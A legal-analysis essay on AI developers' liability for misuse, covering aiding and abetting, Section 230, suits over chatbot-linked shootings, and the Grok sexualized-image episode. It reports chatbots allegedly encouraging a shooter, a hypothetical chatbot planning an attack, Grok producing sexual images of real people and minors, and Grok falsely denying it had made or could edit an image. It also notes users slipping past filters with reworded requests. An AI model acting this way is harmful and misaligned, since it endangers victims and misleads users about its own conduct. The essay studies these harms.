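| Sign of purpose | Backpage | FedEx | An AI company |
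|---|---|---|---|
| How specific was the help? | Staff rewrote ads and kept lists of code words for prostitution | It carried the pharmacies' parcels as it carried anyone's | Staff teach users how to get past safeguards |
| Did it mainly serve wrongdoers? | Its coaching was useful only to people advertising illegal services | Lawful customers received the same service | The company cultivates users who are disproportionately criminal |
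| Did the company shape its business around the crime? | It pursued the market after Craigslist closed its adult section | The pharmacies' parcels were a small part of its business | The company configures its model to make illegal content easier to generate |

By these signs, company D faces a serious risk of criminal liability if nudification is a crime where it operates. C might too, if it advertises where people trade fake nudes. A and B offer an editor that people mostly use lawfully. According to Just Security, general knowledge of misuse, even after warnings, is unlikely to make such a company criminally liable. Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, took a similar position in August 2025, saying that developers of neutral tools generally should not be held responsible for other people's misuse if they have no criminal intent. He was speaking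 about digital assets, but added that the law is "technology neutral".

But the FedEx case only weakly supports these rules, because the government dropped it without explanation before any court could decide whether FedEx's conduct was lawful. UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. The prosecution also had a problem of proof, as the judge wanted to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who had been in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for online pharmacies. FedEx may have avoided conviction because prosecutors couldn't prove what it knew. If so, the outcome is little help in judging a company whose knowledge is well documented.

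Treating all customers alike is also a morally uncomfortable defense, because it lets a company with millions of honest customers keep serving a few it knows to be criminals, as long as it gives them no special treatment. Legislatures can close this gap by making knowledge sufficient for a particular offense. Just Security gives the example of Roman Storm, whom prosecutors charged under a money-transmission statute that covers transferring money known to be connected with crime.

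### Can help be specific if no employee saw it?

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he wants to attack the office he was fired from, and asks when it is busiest and how to get past reception. The chatbot gives him a plan for that building. This help is very specific by the first of Just Security's signs, far more specific than carrying a parcel. But nobody at the company that developed the chatbot knows about the conversation.

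The case for liability starts with the company, which trained the model to fit its answers to each user's situation and charges for that service. A human consultant who gave the same answer would clearly be aiding and abetting. The recommendation algorithms in *Taamneh* only sorted videos that other people had made, while the chatbot wrote the plan. If automated help never counted as aiding and abetting, a company could avoid liability by replacing its staff with software. It would be absurd if Backpage's managers could have escaped conviction by training a model to rewrite the prostitution ads.

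The company would answer that aiding and abetting requires a culpable mind and that nobody there had one. A corporation can be guilty of a crime through what its employees do at work, if they act at least partly for its benefit. According to Just Security, courts may one day ask whether an AI system was acting within the scope of its "employment", but there is no known American case that treats such a system as a legal person. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its website chatbot gave a customer about bereavement fares. That claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the customer had to prove carelessness rather than a culpable mind.

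The company has the better argument under current law. A court could treat the plan as the company's own act and still find that nobody at the company intended to help with an attack. The tailoring proves that the help was substantial, so on the sliding scale a claimant needs less other evidence of intent, but the tailoring can't prove intent by itself.

In the Backpage hypothetical, the managers would have formed the intent before any ad arrived, because they would have trained the model to disguise prostitution ads. A claimant against a chatbot company should therefore look for a decision that a person made, such as removing a refusal because users wanted help with crimes, or restoring the attacker's account after reading his messages. If the company trained its model to refuse such requests and the training failed, the failure suggests carelessness, and the attempt is evidence that the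 company didn't want the crime to happen.

### A manual for murder

Writing that teaches people to commit crimes also raises the question of whether the First Amendment protects it, as it does most speech in the United States. The best-known case is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A man hired James Perry to kill his former wife, their disabled son and the boy's nurse. Perry followed many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that he had ordered from Paladin. The victims' families sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders.

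Paladin wanted a ruling that the First Amendment protected the book regardless of what Paladin had intended. For its motion, it therefore conceded almost everything else, including that it had helped Perry and had intended criminals to use the book to plan murders for hire. The trial judge ruled for Paladin, but a federal appeals court reversed and sent the case to trial. It held that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher that intentionally helps people commit murder by giving them detailed instructions. Paladin settled before the trial began.

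The concession limits the case as a precedent for AI because it removed the question of intent, which an AI company would fight hardest and is unlikely to concede, even for the sake of argument. The appeals court said that a jury could have inferred Paladin's intent even without the concession, from the book's stated purpose, its encouragement of killing, its marketing and its lack of any real lawful use. But no jury considered this evidence, and little of it would apply to a general-purpose chatbot. The court also suggested that the First Amendment may sometimes prevent liability based only on knowing that information could be misused. That would protect the publisher of a chemistry textbook, and perhaps the developer of a chatbot that answers chemistry questions.

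The case against a chatbot's developer is stronger than the case against Paladin in one way and weaker in another. Paladin wrote for anonymous readers and knew nothing about Perry's victims, while a user may tell a chatbot who the target is and get help refining the plan. But Paladin chose to publish that particular text, whereas a developer has usually never seen the answer its model gives. *Rice* would be most useful against a company that trained a model on criminal methods and sold it as a crime planner.

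### Suits over violence planned with a chatbot

Courts are now considering such questions in suits over two mass shootings, one of them at Florida State University in April 2025. In August 2026, a survivor of that shooting sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

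OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a woman's suit over the same shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of a man killed in the attack has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. If OpenAI is right about what it knew, it has a strong defense against any claim of aiding and abetting, however helpful ChatGPT's messages were.

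On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also sued OpenAI, after expanding an investigation of the company to consider criminal charges (WFSU News, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*, 2026). The suit makes consumer-protection claims, and a federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Later that month, Uthmeier asked for a temporary ban on OpenAI's development of new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026). A criminal charge of aiding and abetting the shooting would be much harder to prove, because he would have to show that someone at OpenAI meant to help the gunman.

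The other shooting is harder for OpenAI because it had already noticed the user. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025 but did not tell the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays reporting by *The Guardian*.

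British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco on September 21. The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. This allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*, so the province will need testimony or documents to prove it. Teachers, students and a principal had filed suits on September 2, alleging that OpenAI knew about the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026)). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counted 37 claims after the 30 people joined.

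If these allegations are true, OpenAI knew far more about this user than the gunmakers knew about any dealer. But consciously deciding not to warn the police is different from consciously deciding to help the shooter. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Taamneh* that even a duty to remove ISIS's content would not have turned the social media companies' distant inaction into aiding and abetting. The failure to warn fits better in a negligence claim, which requires no intent to help. The staff's recommendation to call the police is good evidence that they saw a danger, but it also suggests that they wanted to prevent an attack.

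An aiding and abetting claim would be stronger if it concerned what ChatGPT told the shooter after OpenAI had flagged her. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot as telling her, "You can still be twisted", and "Just be clever about it." A person who said this to someone they knew was planning a murder might well be encouraging it. To hold OpenAI liable on that basis, the claimants would have to show that its staff understood what she was planning and chose to let ChatGPT keep advising her. That would be very hard to show if OpenAI had closed her account and she had returned under another name without anyone noticing.

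Prosecutors could also avoid having to prove purpose by charging a company directly with recklessness. Just Security discusses Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose dogs killed a neighbor after about thirty incidents in which they had threatened people or other dogs or been out of control. She had ignored advice to muzzle them, and a jury convicted her of murder though she never wanted anyone to die. Just Security suggests that a developer might face charges if it received repeated, credible warnings that its model was helping with specific and imminent violence and refused to adopt feasible safeguards. One flagged account eight months before an attack is a much weaker warning than Knoller had, unless the messages named a target or a date.

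## Does Section 230 protect a developer from claims over generated content?

A claim that company B was careless, or that it aided its users, may fail early because of *Section 230* of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law that gives online services a defense against many claims over what other people publish through them. If someone libels a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue that person but usually can't sue Meta, which owns Facebook. Courts have not settled whether the defense covers text and pictures that a company's own model generates. For most harmful output that users request, the arguments against protection are stronger.

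### The three parts of the defense

Section 230's central sentence bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". This protects a company only if it runs an online service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and someone else provided that information.

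A web-based image editor easily counts as an online service. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) suggests that a model running offline on the user's own device might not, but that a simple change, such as letting it check the time over the internet, would bring it within the definition.

Section 230 applies only to claims that treat the company as a publisher or speaker, so it doesn't cover some claims about the company's own conduct, such as selling a defective product. Claimants often try to describe their case as one about the company's conduct to avoid the statute.

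Most disputes over generated content depend on who provided the information. An *information content provider* is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of it. Because of the words "in part", one picture can have two providers. If B is partly responsible for creating the fake nude, it has no defense under Section 230, even if the user is responsible too.

Section 230 does not bar federal criminal prosecutions. It also does not cover copyright claims, so Cox could not rely on it.

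### Drop-down menus and blank boxes

To decide who created online content, courts still largely follow *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a ruling by the federal appeals court in California. Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who needed one. Before using the site, people had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and the site used the answers to filter listings. Housing groups sued for discrimination.

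The court held that Section 230 did not protect the questions or the filtering. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* explains that the site took an active role in creating discriminatory content by making people choose answers from a drop-down menu. Under the *material contribution* test, a company loses protection if it contributes to what makes the content unlawful. General help, such as supplying a page layout, is not enough. Copyright law used the same phrase more broadly, to cover any substantial help.

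Roommates.com also had a blank box for additional comments, where some people wrote discriminatory demands. The court held that Section 230 protected the site from liability for those comments because it had only published what people chose to write. A blank box is a *neutral tool*, which works the same way for lawful and unlawful purposes. The court gave the example of an ordinary search engine, which adds nothing unlawful when someone searches for a "white roommate".

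Roommates.com lost its Section 230 defense but was not held liable. In 2012 the same court decided that federal housing law doesn't cover the choice of a roommate.

B's image editor resembles both the menu and the comments box on Roommates.com. Users can type anything into it, as they could in the comments box. But Roommates.com published the comments as written, whereas B's model generates a new picture in response to what the user types.

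### Quoting, summarizing, rewriting and inventing

Suppose a man wants to ruin his former landlord, who has done nothing wrong, and asks a chatbot to help him accuse her of stealing deposits.

The developer is safest if the chatbot finds a web page that makes the accusation and quotes it, because the chatbot is then acting much like a search engine. Henderson and colleagues cite *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), in which a federal appeals court protected Google for the snippets it automatically displays with search results. But even an exact quotation can mislead. Henderson and colleagues describe a system that answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a medical site's list of things *not* to do. Every word came from the site, but the system created the danger by presenting the list as advice on what to do, so a court might refuse protection.

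A developer probably keeps its Section 230 protection if its chatbot summarizes several pages accurately, but probably loses it if the summary adds a criminal conviction that none of the pages mention. German law has no Section 230, but a Munich court made a similar distinction in 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had falsely connected two publishers to scams. Techdirt reported that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and Google as a direct infringer, partly because the linked pages did not support the claim.

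The man might instead paste in his own accusation and ask for a more professional tone. If the chatbot only corrects his grammar, the libel is still his. But if it changes "she kept my deposit" to "she has defrauded dozens of tenants", it has added the most damaging claim itself.

Finally, he might type "write a news story about my landlord stealing deposits", and the chatbot might invent a police investigation and quotations from victims. Henderson and colleagues think that Section 230 will not protect new content of this kind. The model added false evidence that makes the man's basic accusation believable.

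Under the material contribution test, the content of the model's additions matters more than their length. Section 230 might protect the developer if the model wrote a long article that surrounded the man's accusation with harmless filler, but it might not if the model added the single word "convicted" to his own draft.

### Does the prompt make the user the creator?

The best-known judicial comment against protection came from Justice Gorsuch in February 2023, during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a suit over YouTube's recommendations of ISIS videos. He said that AI generates poetry and polemics, which "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that such content is not protected. But he was setting up a question about YouTube and asked the lawyer to assume that the point was right. The Supreme Court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230,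 so his remark only hints at how one justice might vote.

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230 as members of the House, also oppose extending it to chatbots. Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* quotes Cox as saying that, to be protected, a company must not have contributed to creating or developing the content. Their 2023 statements don't bind courts, which have to apply the text Congress passed, but Cox's explanation follows that text closely. The law professor Eugene Volokh reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 article on libel by chatbots, reasoning that the company's own program composes the false statements.

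Jess Miers, a lawyer who writes about internet law, argued in a 2023 article that Section 230 protects developers from claims over generated content. She reasoned that a model's output derives from other people's writing and the user's prompt, so a chatbot is closer to a search engine than to an author. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who wrote about AI-generated advertising, make a related argument about neutral tools, pointing out that a generative tool depends on what the user enters and works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful.

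The strength of this argument depends on the harm the user requested. It is fairly strong for the landlord's libel, because the user thought of the accusation and typed it. It is much weaker when a user asks how to make a nerve agent, because the model supplies all the dangerous information. Even then, the developer might still be protected if the model only quoted a published web page.

Fake nudes fall between these cases, since the face comes from the user and the body from the model. An ordinary photograph of the colleague is lawful, and a nude of an imaginary adult usually is too. Combining them wrongs the colleague, and B's model does the combining. Since Section 230 doesn't protect anyone who is responsible "in part" for the content, B shouldn't be protected even though the user contributed much of it.

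The neutral-tools argument also doesn't account for the difference between finding content and making it. The search engine in *Roommates.com* could only lead people to pages that others had written. A program that writes libels on request produces the text itself, even if it would do so for any user and about any target.

If a user posts a generated nude on a social network, Section 230 usually protects the network. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported a ruling that the statute barred a claim against X over sexual content that a user had posted. The company behind Grok also owns X, so Section 230 could protect it from claims over hosting a picture but not from claims over generating the same picture.

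Developers may also have to choose between a Section 230 defense and a First Amendment defense. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that Section 230 didn't cover TikTok's video recommendations because they were TikTok's own speech. If a developer claims First Amendment protection by calling its model's output its own speech, a court could likewise hold that Section 230 doesn't cover that output.

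Minnesota has the opposite difficulty. Defending a state ban on nudification tools against a challenge by xAI, its attorney general wanted to show that xAI was not speaking and so had no free-speech claim. He told a court that "[f]acilitating content generation by users is all that Grok Imagine does" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026)). Ashley St. Clair, who is suing over sexual images of her, argues that whatever Grok generates is "xAI's own creation", as The Verge reported. Minnesota's statement doesn't bind her, but xAI could quote it to argue that its users create the images.

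### Rulings on advertisements and moderation

As of August 2026, courts had not resolved whether Section 230 applies to the output of generative AI products, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. The closest rulings come from federal trial judges in northern California. They do not bind other courts, and they concern advertisements and moderation rather than products sold as chatbots or image generators.

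In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over scam advertisements on Facebook that used his likeness. Meta's software allegedly changed how advertisements looked to attract more attention. The judge accepted that this could contribute enough to the scam advertisements' illegality to defeat the Section 230 defense, and left the question for later fact-finding.

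*Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) is closer to a case in which the user asked for the harmful output. Investors said they lost money after advertisements on Facebook and Instagram drew them into a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and images from an advertiser's message. Judge Richard Seeborg imagined a scammer who asks for an advertisement promising huge weekly returns and gets back the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady income. He wrote that the scammers inspired such wording, but that it "is still the creation of Meta".

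This reasoning would be bad for B. In the judge's example, the scammer has an unlawful purpose and describes what he wants, but the judge still attributes the new wording to the company. However, this was an early ruling, and the parties still disputed whether Meta's tool had written the false statements in these advertisements.

On the same day, Seeborg ruled for Meta in *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit over a similar scheme. Those plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, not that its AI had written them. Seeborg held that Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers alone had chosen to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and invent their endorsements. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that the statute doesn't cover newly generated material but still covers material that a model copies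 from its index or from the user.

Baran and colleagues think that Seeborg went further than he needed to by treating the wording of the scammers' advertisements as Meta's own creation, when he could have said only that Meta materially contributed to them. They warn that this invites claims of direct liability, which for some wrongs, including false advertising under federal law, requires no proof of intent. Their worry is reasonable, but a ruling on Section 230 only removes a defense, and the investors still had to prove every part of their claims.

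They never got the chance, because in June 2026 Seeborg dismissed the case under a federal statute that bars many state-law suits over false statements connected with buying securities. The investors had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to write the false advertisements, but that same argument made the securities statute apply. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason. These dismissals wouldn't help B, because a fake nude has nothing to do with securities.

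The March ruling also touched on whether a company can be said to know about material that only its software has reviewed. Meta said that its review of the advertisements was automated, so no employee had seen the warning signs. Seeborg was unimpressed, writing that it was "Meta's decision to use technological review tools". Goldman complains that Seeborg gave this hard question too little thought, given how much screening companies now automate. If other judges agree with Seeborg, developers will find it harder to claim that they did not know about requests their own filters had screened.

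In *Ryan v. X* (2024), the court ruled for the company. According to Crowell & Moring, it found no authority for the view that a website loses its protection by using generative AI to moderate content. That makes sense under *Roommates.com*, because removing a person's post doesn't contribute to anything unlawful in the posts that remain.

Courts may soon rule on whether Section 230 covers the output of a chatbot or image generator. In *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors*, Miller (2026) identified one possible test, a suit by three Tennessee teenagers who allege that Grok turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI over the Florida State shooting argue that ChatGPT communicates directly with its users and is not "a passive repository for information" (Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*).

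Some companies may not want to test the Section 230 defense. Character.AI, a chatbot company, didn't raise it in one case, and a commentator told Fortune (2025) that this was a kind of admission that the defense probably wouldn't work. But the company may have left it out for tactical reasons.

Congress could settle the matter. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from the statute's protection, but it didn't become law. The bill is weak evidence that the statute already covers AI, since legislators often propose bills just to remove doubt. Developers could still argue that nobody would propose an exclusion unless it were needed, and Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that the bill suggests the statute might cover AI.

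### Suing over the design instead

Claimants can avoid arguing about who created the content by suing over how the product works. Snapchat once offered a filter that displayed the user's speed. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), the plaintiff alleged that the company had purposely designed this filter to encourage speeding, and Georgia's highest court let the suit continue. A driver who speeds to get a high number on the screen can injure someone without posting anything.

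Lawyers have since used this approach in thousands of suits against social media companies, alleging that features of apps such as Instagram and YouTube make children use the apps compulsively. According to the law firm Benesch, the federal judge overseeing many of these suits together dismissed some of the design claims under Section 230.

State courts have been more receptive. In March 2026, a judge let Minnesota sue TikTok over how its features "are designed to facilitate known harm" rather than over particular videos (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok*, 2026). That month, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for features that had harmed a child's mental health. In April, Massachusetts' highest court let a similar suit against Meta continue, reasoning that the state was complaining about "Meta's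 own conduct" (Crowell & Moring, *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*).

Meta asked the California judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content rather than to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. This is a serious argument, since an app that endlessly played blank videos would probably addict nobody. Goldman also criticized the Massachusetts court, in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, for interpreting the 1996 text afresh after courts had decided more than a thousand cases about it.

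If the colleague sued B for failing to build a filter, B could adapt Meta's argument and say that the missing filter harmed nobody until a user asked for a nude. But Meta's argument concerns videos that its users filmed, whereas B's own product draws the harmful part of the picture. If B counts as one of the picture's creators, the colleague can get past Section 230 without a design claim. D is in a worse position still, because its undressing mode is itself a design feature.

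The design approach is more useful to claimants when a model mainly repeats other people's words. Suppose a chatbot quotes a web page about suicide methods to a user who has just said he wants to die. Section 230 might protect the developer from liability for the quotation, but the user's family could still claim that the product failed to respond to an obvious emergency. The developer would reply that this is only another way of suing over the quotation, and some judges would agree.

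Even if Section 230 protects a developer, the defense may take longer to end a lawsuit. On August 10, 2026, the federal appeals court in California ruled in the social media litigation that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick of Techdirt called this "a huge deal" because he thinks the statute's main benefit was ending baseless cases as early as possible.

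### Does reducing harm cost a developer its protection?

Henderson and colleagues worry that the statute could reward developers for doing nothing to make their systems safer. For example, one company might offer health advice through a system that copies passages word for word from the web, including pages that encourage suicide. Another might pay contractors to write careful answers and train its model on them, but the model occasionally gives a dangerous answer. The first company has the better claim to protection because other people wrote everything its system displays, while the second looks more like the author of its model's answers, even though it tried to make them safer.

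Ratings from ordinary users might not have this effect, because they come from third parties. But relying on the public is risky. Users of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016, quickly manipulated it into producing large amounts of harmful speech.

Congress passed Section 230 partly because online services could reduce their legal risk by not moderating. In 1995 a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's libel, in part because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Henderson and colleagues fear that generative AI could bring back this incentive. Training a model against a particular harm could also help a claimant prove that the company knew about it. And a developer that quotes more from individual sources to avoid liability for generated content weakens its defense against copyright claims.

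Their remedy relies on Section 230(c)(2), which protects services that remove material in good faith because they consider it obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". They argue that courts should read it broadly, so that a developer who would not otherwise be liable for its model's design does not become liable for trying in good faith to remove false speech. They reject both blanket immunity and blanket liability for AI, and doubt that even a broad reading would cover a model whose messages the company wrote itself. Adam Candeub and Volokh read "otherwise objectionable" more narrowly, to cover only the kinds of speech that governments have traditionally regulated in telecommunications.

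The worry is more convincing for search assistants than for image editors. A search assistant can quote or write its own text, and its developer may lose protection if it writes. Company A's editor draws new bodies whether or not it has been trained to refuse some requests, so A probably had little protection to lose. When the editor does refuse, the person in the photograph also has nothing to sue over. The remedy could still help A if a claimant used A's filter as evidence that A knew about the misuse, provided that courts extend the principle from false speech to fake nudes. B could not rely on the remedy, because B has made no effort to stop the requests.

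## What in a product's design shows that its maker wanted the misuse?

Claims of inducement and of aiding and abetting depend heavily on what a company wanted. Companies rarely admit to wanting their users to hurt people, so claimants try to infer intent from how the company designed, promoted and ran its product. The best-documented example is xAI's Grok, which produced sexualized pictures of real people on a huge scale around New Year 2026. The suits over those pictures are still pending, and most public information about xAI's decisions comes from its own posts or from the people suing it.

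### The Grok episode

Users of X can tag Grok's account in a reply and ask it to alter a picture that somebody else has posted, and it posts the result publicly. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in *Doe v. xAI*, which a South Carolina woman filed on January 23, paying users had an early version of this feature from about August 2024, and everyone had it from December 24, 2025. The Independent dates the tool for altering real photographs to December 29.

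Requests to undress women spread quickly. On December 31 xAI's founder, Elon Musk, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for *The New York Times* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) of the three Tennessee teenagers who are suing xAI, a member of the company's technical staff replied on January 1 to someone who had pointed out that Grok would put children in bikinis, and Musk posted "Poor Grok" with a laughing emoji the next day.

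X limited the Grok account's image tools to paying users on January 8, and on January 14 it announced measures to stop the account from showing real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website.

Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York in mid-January (Delouya and Gold, *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*). xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her case there (Law360, *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). The teenagers sued in March, as did Baltimore, whose claims rest on a local consumer-protection ordinance (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026). Oregon and Virginia followed on November 23.

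The known rulings in the American suits by victims concern procedure and don't address what xAI intended. A California federal judge let women whom Grok depicted in sexual situations keep their names secret in a proposed class action, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that xAI also failed to pause the case or move it to Texas.

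### How many pictures?

On January 22, the *Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign and research group, published the most widely quoted estimates. An earlier report, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), used a separate set of images.

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million, December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of anyone | 65 percent, or about 3 million, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children |
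| *The New York Times* | 525,000 posted from January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41 percent, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posted over nine days |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53 percent |

The Center classified a picture as sexualized if it showed a sexual position, revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or fluid meant to look sexual, so an ordinary beach photo could count. The *Times* used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to identify the sexual ones. People then checked a selection. The *Times* called its estimate conservative but gave no error rate.

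The Center's figure for children comes from 101 pictures in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With so few pictures, chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Chance has a proportionally much smaller effect on the larger figure, about 30,000 either way. (The teenagers' complaint gives the sample as 200,000, which would make both estimates look more precise than they are.) Classification mistakes could matter more, because the Center relied partly on AI and age is hard to judge in a generated picture. AI Forensics estimated that 2 percent of pictures showed people who looked 18 or younger, about four times the Center's share, but it included pictures that weren't sexual.

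None of these methods can tell whether the person in a picture was real or had consented, so it would be wrong to say that Grok undressed three million people. The estimates also leave out whatever users made privately in the app. They are good evidence of what users wanted, and that xAI could hardly have missed the misuse once it had started, but they are little evidence of what xAI wanted beforehand.

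### Promotion

xAI openly wanted Grok to produce sexual content, which is mostly lawful when the people are imaginary adults or have agreed to it. The suits are about real people who had not agreed, and about children. Evidence that xAI wanted the first kind of picture doesn't automatically show that it wanted the others.

Much of the evidence from advertising is weaker because it plainly encouraged people to make sexual pictures but didn't mention photographs of real people. When xAI launched Grok in 2023, it said that Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". In July 2025 an employee wrote that Grok Imagine, the company's new image and video generator, had "a spicy mode that can do nudity". In August Musk defended the mode by comparing it to the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats, and the teenagers' lawyers think he meant that pornography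 helped VHS to win. An October announcement recommended the mode to creators of "edgier, more visually daring narratives".

Musk's bikini picture is closer to the misuse, because it showed the same edit that users were making to other people's photographs. The number of images rose fourteenfold after he posted it. But Musk was joking about himself. xAI had also only just opened the tool to everyone, so it's hard to separate the effect of his post from the effect of the launch. "Poor Grok" sounds more like indifference than encouragement.

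The teenagers also quote posts from Grok's own account. In November 2025 the account posted instructions for reaching spicy mode, and around New Year it posted an acknowledgment that Grok had altered pictures of girls. A chatbot probably wrote these posts. When Doe complained to Grok about her picture, the reply denied that Grok had made the picture or could edit images at all. Neither the posts nor the reply is much evidence of what managers thought, unless an employee wrote or approved it.

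### Features

xAI's Spicy mode is the feature most like company D's undressing mode. Doe alleges that in August 2025 a reporter asked for images of Taylor Swift, without requesting nudity, and received topless videos. She also alleges that the mode almost always showed women topless, whatever the user had asked for. If so, xAI's product added nudity by default, even for a real and very recognizable person.

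xAI's best answer is that spicy mode belonged to Grok Imagine, while the counted pictures came from the Grok account on X. Doe's own picture came from that account too. It showed her in a bikini, not naked, so spicy mode may have had nothing to do with it.

The account had a different flaw. It let anyone alter a stranger's photograph and posted the result where the stranger's friends and colleagues might see it. xAI could have let people choose whether Grok could edit their pictures, which 35 attorneys general later requested, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). The design has an innocent explanation, since people enjoy posting silly edits as replies and the account also answers every other kind of request in public.

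The teenagers mention that Grok supposedly wouldn't draw complete nudity on X, so users asked for transparent bikinis instead. This helps xAI a little. Somebody there had apparently thought about how explicit a picture could be but not about who was in it, which suggests carelessness more than an intent to humiliate people.

### The system prompt

xAI publishes the standing instructions it gives Grok. A version from November 2025 tells the model to "assume good intent" and adds that "'teenage' or 'girl' does not necessarily imply underage". Another version says that, apart from its listed policies, Grok has "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". Jess Asato's London suit relies on the same two instructions. A separate safety prompt forbids sexual material involving children, including fictional material, but Doe alleges that nothing in it protects adults from fake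 nudes.

Developers have a legitimate reason to write instructions like these, because models sometimes refuse harmless requests and a "teenager" may be a nineteen-year-old adult. The November version also says that there are no restrictions on *fictional* adult content, which doesn't obviously cover an edited photograph of a real woman. The files are instructions for a chatbot, so a claimant would have to show that they also affected how Grok handled image requests.

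The line about teenagers still counts against xAI. There is little reason to write it except for requests where the person's age matters, and it gives users the benefit of the doubt in those requests, where a mistake would be worst. Whoever wrote it had therefore thought about the risk. This supports a finding that xAI was reckless about pictures of children, though the safety prompt is evidence that xAI did not want them.

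Doe notes that OpenAI and Google do not publish their system prompts. A court should be cautious when comparing them with xAI, because xAI's published prompts provide evidence against it that nobody has about its rivals. If developers regularly lose cases because of the prompts they publish, they will stop publishing them.

### Training data

Doe alleges that OpenAI and Google filter sexual and abusive images out of their training data and that xAI did not. By itself, this supports only the claim that xAI permitted the misuse, not that it wanted it. A developer might keep nude images because a model trained without them draws bodies badly, or because it hasn't filtered its data yet.

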